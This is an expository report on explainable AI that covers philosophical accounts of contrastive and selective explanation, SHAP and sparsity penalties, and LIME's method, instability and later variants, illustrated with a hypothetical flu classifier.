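# Selective, contrastive and audience-dependent explanations of AI decisions

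## What makes an explanation selective, contrastive and fitted to its audience

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems, such as why a program refused a loan, marked a scan as cancer or labelled a photograph as a spider. A program computes its output from its input by arithmetic, so in principle anyone who has the program can print the whole calculation. Hardly anybody wants the whole calculation, because a single output of a large neural network can take billions of multiplications, and a person who read them all would probably still not know why the loan was refused.

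The causes of a house fire go back without limit and include the oxygen in the room, the wiring and the electrician's decision to take up the trade, yet an investigator who names only the wiring still explains the fire. Philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades how people choose which causes to give. They have found that everyday explanations are selective, which means that they give a few of the causes and leave out the rest. Everyday explanations are also contrastive, which means that they answer the question "why this rather than that?", even when nobody mentions the "that". The outcome that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative that someone compares it with is called the foil. How good an explanation is also depends on who receives it, what that person knows and what that person has to do, which this report calls audience-dependence.

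### Why this rather than that

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), a study of how people infer an unstated foil, opens with the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that that was where the money was. His answer is almost a good one, because it is true and cites a real cause. But it explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, and the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

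The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen built this observation into a definition in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), crediting the idea to earlier work by Bengt Hannson and others. If we stress "apple" in "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the question is why he did not eat some other fruit. If we stress "eat", the question may be why he did not hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question therefore has a topic P and a contrast class X, a set of alternatives to P that the people talking usually take for granted. A good answer gives information that favours P over the alternatives in X.

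Another of his examples concerns paresis, a disease that strikes some people with untreated syphilis. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when her other sons do not, and the answer is that he had latent, untreated syphilis. Now suppose somebody asks why he has paresis just after hearing that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis too. This question has no answer, even though the man and his illness are the same, because the questioner is comparing him with the other club members instead of his brothers.

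"Favours" is hard to define. Hannson proposed that an answer is good if, given the answer, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. Van Fraassen rejected this because people who take vitamin C for a cold almost always recover, so the vitamin would pass Hannson's test as an explanation of recovery over non-recovery even if it had no effect on colds.

Peter Lipton, the philosopher who named the fact and the foil, based his account on causes, where Hannson had used probabilities. *Making a Difference* starts with a famine in India, which a peasant blames on the drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to stock food reserves. Both name real causes. The drought may explain why there is famine in India this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries.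 Lipton's rule, which he later called the Difference Condition, is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why he fell ill and Jones did not. The rule is modeled on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment, but is used to choose among causes rather than to discover them.

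Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything to an explanation. Dennis Temple argued that "P rather than Q" just means "P and not-Q", so explaining why P happened and why Q did not is enough. David-Hillel Ruben held a similar view, but added that P's occurrence must have prevented Q. If they are right, a system that could fully explain its outputs would have nothing more to explain when a user names a foil.

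Lipton treated the view as a two-step procedure, first explaining P and then noting that P ruled out Q, and replied that people's actual explanations do not work that way. Suppose Johnson wins a race after taking steroids, which Williams also took but Christie did not. The steroids explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Yet his victory ruled out both rivals, so on the two-step view whatever explains one contrast should explain the other. The procedure also fails where fact and foil could both have happened, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from developing it too. Elsewhere Lipton added that a contrast can be easier to explain than the bare fact. His taste for modern plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* that night, but not why he went out at all.

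That seems enough to answer the simple version of the objection, but a subtler version survives. Christopher Hitchcock proposed that to explain P rather than Q is to explain P while taking it as given that one of the two happened, which makes a contrastive explanation part of a fuller one. Someone building a tool to explain AI decisions can accept either view, because on both the foil, Q, determines which part of the explanation to give. But the builder still faces two problems that Lipton left open. The first is deciding which absences are relevant. The philosopher David Lewis once went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him and Oxford had not, and it is irrelevant that Cambridge had not invited him either. The second is what to do when there are several differences between fact and foil and some of them favor the foil.

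### Picking a few causes

Naming a foil shortens the list of causes, but often not by enough. Tim Miller's survey of this literature for AI researchers, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes a causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton drew for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. The chain had more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, but people who explain the crash mention very few.

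In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who was killed when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hit his car. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left work early. Participants imagined themselves as his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo the unusual route in the first version and the early departure in the second. They changed what was abnormal, which was not necessarily the least probable event. When Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to sympathise with the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done.

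Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, developed abnormality into a theory and supported it with two experiments. They argued that people call a condition the cause when it departs from what is normal. For example, people explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the shuttle would not have burned without oxygen. Every shuttle launches through oxygen, but most have sound seals. People choose the seals even though, as Miller points out, oxygen is the more certain cause, since the seals were only a likely one.

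Controllability also affects which events people select. In an experiment by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she dies. He had been delayed by his decision to stop at a bar and by three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. When asked to undo something, participants overwhelmingly chose the bar stop, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They chose a stop less often when an asthma attack had forced it on him. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne then compared several things a man might choose to do on the way home, and found that people more readily treated less proper choices, such as stopping for a burger, as causes.

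The philosopher Germund Hesslow thought that relevance underlies all these criteria for selecting causes. He argued that an explanation concerns an object, a reference class of other objects, and a property that the object has and the others lack. These mostly determine which causes are selected, because the relevant causes are the ones that differ between the object and the class. Hesslow wrote that "what are being selected are essentially questions". The preference for abnormal causes then seems to come from a default foil, such as an ordinary shuttle launch that did not explode. The preference for controllable causes may also come from a default foil, such as an evening on which Mr Bianchi went straight home.

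Van Fraassen doubted that there is any fact about which cause is *the* cause. He borrowed a case from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen denied that the four answers add up to the whole truth. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the shrubbery gone, the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and imagines better brakes, and nobody can do both at once. He also collected the rules that philosophers had offered for picking out the real cause, and these conflicted. Under one, it was the factor people control most; under another, it was often a factor they do not control. He held that science determines which factors are relevant, and context determines which of them counts as the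 cause.

In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall says that most writers since Mill have agreed that the question of which causes to cite has only a pragmatic answer. Franklin-Hall disagrees, and proposes that good selections balance abstraction (leaving out detail) with stability (roughly, the explanation would still hold if background conditions shifted). This disagreement matters for software. If selection is wholly pragmatic, no algorithm can choose the right causes from a model without information about the person asking. If Franklin-Hall is right, an algorithm could do at least part of the choosing from the causal structure.

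The experiments are limited because they record which causes people mentally undo, mention or rate highly, mostly in short stories about human mishaps. People can prefer a bad explanation partly because it is short. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms might come from one disease or from several at once. Participants preferred the single disease, and this preference weakened but persisted when she gave them figures that made the combination more probable. They chose the combination only when it was a good deal more probable.

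### Explanation as conversation

Hilton's later work starts from the observation that explaining, unlike finding a cause, takes two people. Someone explains something *to someone*. An engineer can diagnose a fault alone, but an explanation of the fault has to close a gap in a particular listener's knowledge, and so it comes under the ordinary rules of talk. The philosopher Paul Grice had set these out as four groups of maxims for cooperative conversation:

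- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton (1991) applied Grice's maxims directly to causal explanation, asking that an explanation be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. The explainer must still first identify the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. If the question is why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, an answer might be that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. The maxims then determine how much of that answer a given listener needs. A listener who already knows which countries had nuclear weapons in 1945 learns nothing from it. The maxim of quantity also explains why people don't mention oxygen when they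 explain the Challenger disaster, since everybody knows it was present.

In *Attribution in conversational context* (1993), Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows. Participants read a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school. They then explained the assault to somebody who supposedly knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to pick a single abnormal cause that their listener had not heard about, so the same participant's explanation changed with the listener. Participants who watched closely how they came across to others tailored their explanations no more than anyone else, and if anything a little less.

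Irrelevant information makes people give less weight to relevant information, as Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found. They told participants that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to guess his grades. Adding facts irrelevant to his grades moved both groups' guesses towards the middle. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect disappeared. People seem to assume that an explainer includes each fact for a reason. A screen listing twenty factors behind a decision may therefore be worse than one listing three, even if all twenty are correct, because the weak factors dilute the strong ones.

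Listeners differ in the kind of causal information they need, as well as the amount. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son answers that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. That answer would usually be impertinent, but if the two are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is what he wants to know.

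Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this idea. They represent the listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible, and an explanation as information that rules out enough of them to identify the cause. The same sentence can therefore explain an event to one person and be uninformative to another who has already ruled those situations out. Halpern and Pearl also allow for a listener who does not know how the causes work, in which case the explanation has to describe the mechanism. Formal theories before *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) wrote features such as contrast into the definition of an explanation. The 2025 paper assumes only that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, usually causal ones, and derives several of those features from the dynamics of conversation. If the derivation is sound, a system that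 modelled its listener well would not need a separate method for producing each feature.

### Miller's synthesis, and a word with two meanings

These literatures had little effect on AI until Miller's survey of more than 250 social science publications, which appeared in a journal in 2019 after circulating the year before. Miller complained that researchers were building explanations to suit their own intuitions about what a good one looks like, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps somebody who does not. He called this "the inmates running the asylum". His four findings were that explanations are contrastive, that people select them with certain biases, that explanations are social, and that probabilities matter less than one would think. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam wants to know the cause, and will not be content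 to hear that most students got about 50%.

To show what contrast would mean for a machine, Miller imagined a program that classifies arthropods. Asked why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, it should cite the spider's eight legs, since beetles have six. Asked why another picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, it should cite the fly's five eyes against the beetle's two and leave out legs, since both have six. The contrast can also be with something other than another label. Miller reports a scheme by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, in which a person may ask why an object has one property rather than another, why it has a property that a second object lacks, or why it has changed since an earlier time. Someone refused credit might ask why the bank refused the application rather than approving it, why it approved a neighbour's, or why it approved their own last year.

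At the time, Miller knew of no work in AI that used these human habits to select an explanation from a set of causes. He suggested that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes work better than the most likely one. This advice deserves caution because it conflicts with Grice's maxim of quality and with the interests of anyone who has to decide whether to believe the machine.

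He was careful about the word "counterfactual", which writers still confusingly use for both an imagined outcome and an imagined cause. A foil is an imagined outcome, such as a cold instead of flu, or approval instead of refusal. A counterfactual explanation, in the sense now common in AI, states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, such as "with £2,000 more income the bank would have approved". A contrastive explanation starts from two outcomes and identifies what separated them. The two kinds of explanation are related, since Lipton himself thought that people who ask about Smith and Jones often want to know what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well. But they can give different answers about the same decision.

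### One diagnosis, two foils

A hypothetical classifier reads three symptoms and adds up a score for each of three illnesses. A patient has a fever, aches and sneezing.

| Symptom | Flu | Cold | Allergy | Flu minus cold | Flu minus allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Aches | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sneezing | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Flu scores highest with 6, against 5 for a cold and 3 for an allergy. Someone who asks only "why flu?" can read the flu column, where fever counts most, then aches, then sneezing. The order changes when the question includes a foil. Fever best explains why the output was flu rather than a cold. Aches explain nothing in that comparison because they add 2 to both totals, just as syphilis explained nothing once Jones had it too. Aches best explain why the output was flu rather than an allergy, with a difference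 of 3. Sneezing adds a point to flu but counts against it in both comparisons, because it adds more to each rival.

Subtracting the columns also resolves the two problems Lipton left open, at least in a model this simple. The absences that count are gaps between two scores for the same symptom, and differences in opposite directions offset each other. Flu leads by 2 points on fever and a cold leads by 1 on sneezing, so flu wins by 1. Hitchcock's proposal gives the same result. Many classifiers turn their raw scores, or logits, into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Here that makes flu about 71% likely and a cold about 26%. If the illness must be one of those two, the probability of flu rises to 73%, which depends only on the one-point gap between them and not on the allergy scores.

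The counterfactual explanations here assume that an absent symptom scores zero for every illness. Without the fever, flu would score 3 and a cold 4, so "with no fever, the output would have been a cold" is a true counterfactual explanation, and it names the same symptom as the contrastive one. With an allergy as the foil, the two explanations differ. Aches best explain why the output was flu rather than an allergy, but removing them only ties flu and allergy at 4. Changing the output to an allergy requires removing both the aches and the fever.

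What an explanation should include depends on who it is for. The patient already knows her symptoms and very likely came in thinking she had a cold. She needs one sentence saying that the program suggested flu rather than a cold because she has a fever, and that her aches would fit either. She doesn't need the allergy scores. A developer might be looking at the same case because a doctor later confirmed an allergy. The foil is then allergy, and the developer's task is to find the fault. The developer needs the whole last column, including the 2 points by which sneezing favoured allergy, and will want to know whether a score of −1 for aches under allergy makes medical sense. Both explanations are accurate, but the patient would have little use for a column of numbers, and the remark about fever would lead the developer away from the suspect score.

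### Scoring, checking and pruning explanations

Each column of the table is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. In a model that only adds its inputs' contributions, these scores can be read directly from the model. Most models multiply and combine their inputs in ways that don't provide a separate score for each one, so a method is needed to calculate the scores.

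SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. It borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start with none of the patient's features known, so that the best guess at the output is its average over some reference group. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and there are *n* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

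φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. Suppose a model outputs 4 if fever and aches are both present and 0 otherwise, and that the reference case has neither. Reveal fever first and it adds nothing, after which aches add 4. Reveal aches first and the roles reverse. Each symptom therefore gets 2.

SHAP values always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, so they contain a contrast even if the user doesn't notice it. In the earlier example, the patient's flu score was 6. If 40% of a clinic's patients have a fever, 50% have aches and 60% are sneezing, the average flu score is 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.8. The patient's SHAP values are then 1.8 for fever, 1.0 for aches and 0.4 for sneezing, which sum to 3.2, the difference between 2.8 and 6. If she were compared instead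 with a ward where every patient has a fever, her SHAP value for fever would be zero, although neither she nor the classifier had changed. As in van Fraassen's country club example, a factor shared by everyone in the comparison group can't explain why one member differs from the rest. The foil here is the average patient in whichever group the developer picked as the reference, whereas a patient who asks "why not a cold?" wants a comparison between two diagnoses. A developer who knows to do so can answer her by computing SHAP values for the difference between the flu score and the cold score.

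Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output. An unfaithful explanation can still make the output easy to predict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that might recognise cars by the car body or by the highway in the background, since the two so often appear together in training photographs. Suppose the classifier uses the highway, but someone explains its outputs by the car body. A person who believed this explanation would predict the outputs very well for photographs of cars on highways, but would probably be wrong about a photograph of a car in a field.

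A faithful explanation can also leave out a lot and still allow good predictions. Suppose we tell someone only that the flu classifier leans towards flu when there is a fever. There are seven possible combinations with at least one of the three symptoms, and five of them produce a clear winner. The rule "flu if there is a fever, otherwise something else" is right in all five. But it doesn't help them tell a cold from an allergy, so how simulatable the classifier becomes depends on what the person has to predict.

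Leaving things out on purpose calls for a rule, and the usual one is the L1 penalty. The aim is sparsity, which means having few non-zero parts, such as few features with any weight. Suppose that fitting a model to data, with no penalty, gives four features the coefficients 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. The L1 penalty adds to the fitting error a cost proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the simplest case, where the features do not overlap in the information they carry, each coefficient can be treated separately. If *a* is the original coefficient, the new one is the value *b* that makes

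½(*b* − *a*)² + 0.5|*b*|

as small as possible. For a positive *b* the slope of this expression is *b* − *a* + 0.5, which is zero at *b* = *a* − 0.5. That works only if *a* is larger than 0.5. For a smaller *a*, any step away from zero costs more in penalty than it saves in error, so the best *b* is exactly zero. Negative coefficients behave as the mirror image. The rule, then, is to move every coefficient 0.5 towards zero and to stop at zero any that would cross it. The four coefficients become 2.5, 0.7, 0 and 0, and the explanation now has two features in it.

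A squared penalty shrinks every coefficient but removes none. If 0.25*b*² replaces 0.5|*b*|, the best *b* is *a* divided by 1.5, which gives 2.0, 0.8, 0.27 and −0.13. The square flattens out near zero, so reducing a small coefficient to zero barely lowers the penalty, whereas the absolute value falls at the same rate all the way to zero.

The L1 penalty makes the surviving coefficients smaller than the data alone would make them, and where two features carry much the same information, it may keep one and drop the other for no reason that a reader would recognise. LIME, a method that explains one prediction with a few features, can use this penalty to choose them. The penalty selects features by the size of their scores, which depends on the question. With a threshold of 1, it turns the scores 3, 2 and 1 in the table's flu column into 2, 1 and 0, which keeps aches in the explanation. In the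 column for flu minus cold, it turns 2, 0 and −1 into 1, 0 and 0, which leaves only fever, the feature the patient needed to hear about.

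## LIME: explaining one prediction with a few features

The flu classifier in the previous section came with a table of scores that anyone could read, but most classifiers don't. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a small table like this for one prediction at a time, without looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds of features contribute to it, even if they can see every weight. They also thought that the right form of explanation depends on the audience. Machine learning practitioners may be able to understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

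LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Its explanations are local, meaning that they have to match the model only for inputs close to the one being explained. The method assumes that even a complicated model is roughly linear near that input, which is often reasonable but sometimes false.

### From one input to K features

Suppose a classifier gives a product review a 90% chance of being negative. LIME explains this in five steps:

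1. Make several thousand variants of the review, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability of "negative".
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
4. Choose K words with the lasso, which is a linear fit with an L1 penalty.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities using only those K words, and show the user its coefficients.

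The linear model is a stand-in for the classifier. In symbols, LIME looks for the stand-in *g* that makes

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

as small as possible, where *f* is the classifier, *x* is the original input and πₓ is the weighting by closeness to *x*. The first term is the local error,

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

Here *z* is a variant as the classifier receives it, and *z*′ is the same variant as a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain. The error grows when the stand-in and the classifier disagree on a variant, but only very slightly if that variant is far from the original. The weight is πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

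The second term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a stand-in with up to K features and to infinity for one with more, so a stand-in with more than K features is never chosen, however accurate it is. Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 words from 50. They instead used a shortcut they called K-LASSO, which starts with an L1 penalty large enough to make every coefficient zero and reduces it until K features have entered. It then refits those features without the penalty, using ordinary least squares, which undoes the lasso's shrinking of their coefficients.

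The kernel width can change LIME's explanation considerably. The model from the previous section outputs 4 when fever and aches are both present and 0 otherwise, and SHAP gave each symptom 2. There are only four variants, so LIME can use them all. If *D*² is the number of symptoms switched off and σ is 1, the weights are 1 for the original patient, 0.37 for each variant missing one symptom and 0.14 for the variant missing both. The best linear fit then gives each symptom about 2.9. A very wide kernel weights the four variants equally and gives each symptom 2. A very narrow one gives each almost 4, which is how much the score would drop if either symptom were removed. None of these numbers is wrong, but a user who sees only the bar chart can't tell which kernel width produced it.

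### Words and superpixels

LIME's explanations can use different features from the classifier's. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. A layperson couldn't interpret a coefficient on any of these numbers. LIME therefore switches whole words on and off in text. It divides images into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as a piece of sky, and switches a patch off by painting it grey.

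Google's Inception network labeled a photograph containing an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar" with 32% probability, "acoustic guitar" with 24% and "Labrador" with 21%. For "electric guitar", LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But LIME explains each label separately, and acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the highlighted patches don't show why the network ranked electric above acoustic.

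LIME compares the picture with the same picture after patches have been painted over. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) point out in *GLIME* that if the paint is black, the method may miss black pixels that matter, because painting over them changes nothing.

The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone is everywhere in the picture, so no set of patches can explain the label.

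### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers that relied on known features. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most 10 features for any input, and LIME's lists of 10 recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The limit made the test easier, since a list of 10 could include every feature the classifier used.

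People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were then asked to choose between two classifiers that sort documents into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on raw newsgroup posts, including their headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about religion. The other, trained on cleaned-up posts, scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by the score on held-out posts would therefore have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

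Each participant saw explanations of six documents, with six words in each explanation, and there were 100 participants in each condition. They were generally good at picking the better classifier, and did best with LIME. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the label changes, also worked well. Participants did better when an algorithm chose six documents that between them covered the important words than when the documents were chosen at random. In another test, Mechanical Turk workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Three rounds of this, taking under 11 minutes in total, made the worse classifier much more accurate on the web pages.

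In LIME's best-known test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with the patches LIME had picked out. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

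That is a large change for such a small study, but there was no control group. Every student saw the photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without help. The researchers had also planted a flaw that image patches show very well, and a classifier that relied on sepia tone would have been a much harder test.

### The reasons change from run to run

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change from one run to the next, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME repeatedly on the same input and counted how often each feature appeared in the explanation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, did the same with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction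 100 times, using 1,000 variants and listing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, so a doctor who ran LIME twice could get different reasons for the same diagnosis.

The usual measure of agreement here is the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, Zhou and colleagues found an average of 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two lists of five typically shared only one or two features.

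The lasso causes part of the trouble. It adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that correlates best with what the features already chosen leave unexplained. In the model that needs both fever and aches, the two symptoms tie exactly, so with K = 1 and randomly drawn variants, the patient hears about one of them at random. Correlated measurements can cause near-ties, because a model trained on both the perimeter and the area of a tumour can use either. A user who sees only one of them may conclude that the other doesn't matter.

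Zhou and colleagues proposed S-LIME, which tests each choice of feature before accepting it. If a fresh draw of variants could easily reverse the order of the two leading candidates, S-LIME draws more variants and starts again. When the gap between the candidates is half as clear as it needs to be, S-LIME needs four times as many variants. With up to 10,000 variants, the average Jaccard index for the tumour lists rose from 0.59 to 0.85, and the first four features were the same every time. With up to 100,000, the index reached 1.0 for one sepsis patient and 0.78 for the other. No number of variants can separate two features that matter equally, so the method needs a cap. The extra variants also take time, because running the model is most of the work in LIME. Cutting the number of runs makes the inconsistency worse, as *BayLIME* (2020) notes.

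Tan and colleagues found a different cause in LIME's standard settings for images, which use a squared penalty instead of the lasso. With the default kernel width of 0.25, each patch switched off multiplies a variant's weight by about one ten-millionth. A typical variant of a picture with 20 patches has 10 of them off, which gives it a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every variant therefore has a negligible effect on the fit, the penalty dominates, and the coefficients end up near zero in an order that depends heavily on chance. Even with more than 2,000 variants, the Jaccard index between lists of 20 patches was about 0.4. Their fix is to draw variants close to the original, instead of drawing them everywhere and giving the distant ones less weight. One version converges to the same answer as LIME but stabilizes after 200 to 400 variants.

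Simpler methods can also make LIME give the same explanation each time. A developer can fix the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, but this only repeats one arbitrary draw. The developer can instead replace the random variants with real cases from the training data, although *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that this may approximate the model badly where such cases are scarce.

### Short lists that misdescribe the model

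An explanation can be stable and still unfaithful. If K is 1 in the two-symptom model and the lasso happens to select fever, the stand-in predicts 2.9 for everyone with a fever, while the model outputs 4 for those who also have aches and 0 for those who don't. More variants would not fix this, because the error comes from limiting the explanation to one feature and using a linear stand-in.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a linear stand-in could fail in this way, and suggested measuring how well it fits the variants and showing the user the result. Tan and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the stand-in reproduces. They found that R² was nearly zero for LIME on photographs at the default kernel width. The stand-in was almost a constant, but the software could still rank its coefficients and colour in the top patches. GLIME fitted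 consistently better.

People also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 in two tests with 10 participants each. When the model's prediction was correct, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When the prediction was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The second gap is encouraging, but an explanation can match what people expect without accurately describing how the model made its prediction.

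It is hard to say which repair works best. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed dozens of LIME variants and found that about half had no public code, and that many papers compared their method only with the original LIME. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability was still the most frequent criticism of LIME nine years after the method appeared.

### Adapting LIME to generated text

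LIME can fit a line to a classifier's probability, but a language model outputs text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) turns that text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the altered input. Otherwise, it is how similar the new answer is to the original. The paper's version of LIME, C-LIME, starts with whole sentences and can then break a few of them into phrases or words. It also switches off only a few parts at a time and limits the number of altered inputs to a small multiple of the number of parts, such as 10 times that number, whereas LIME uses thousands by default.

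Faithfulness was measured by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input and recording how far the score of the original answer fell. C-LIME beat a version of SHAP on all five pairs of model and dataset, but the margin varied widely, from 14.7 against 10.7 for a small summariser to 61.2 against 59.4 for a question-answering model. Simply removing one part at a time scored 14.1 and 59.9 in those two cases, so C-LIME's more elaborate fit added little there.

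*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used the lasso to find which sentences in a set of supplied documents had led a model to its answer. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences and the method needed only 32 variants of the documents. An ordinary linear fit can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations, but the lasso can come close if most of the true coefficients are near zero. Here, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect on the answer. In general, removing a sentence seldom changed the probability of the answer by a factor of two or more. LIME keeps its list of features short to help the reader, but for these answers a short list was also a roughly accurate description of the model.

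Removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing random words. A text with random words missing is barely English, and a model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model treats normal text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this problem for classifiers by having a language model write fluent variants. For generated text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to keep or remove whole sentences. LIME can also be expensive with a commercial model, because every variant requires another paid query. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the commercial model once and uses a smaller open model to score the answer under each variant. This is much cheaper, but the scores describe the smaller model, which may be sensitive to different parts of the input.

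### Does the evidence help anyone predict the model?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared this kind of evidence with the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Hong and Roth put 1,204 pairs of questions to three small open models, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The study therefore measured simulatability for a machine, not for people.

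The influential sentences and words came from a SHAP-like method in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' framework, not from C-LIME. They were either quoted in a fixed template or rewritten by another language model as a fluent sentence. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge predicted the exact answer.

| Explanation given to the judge | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
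| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's own explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
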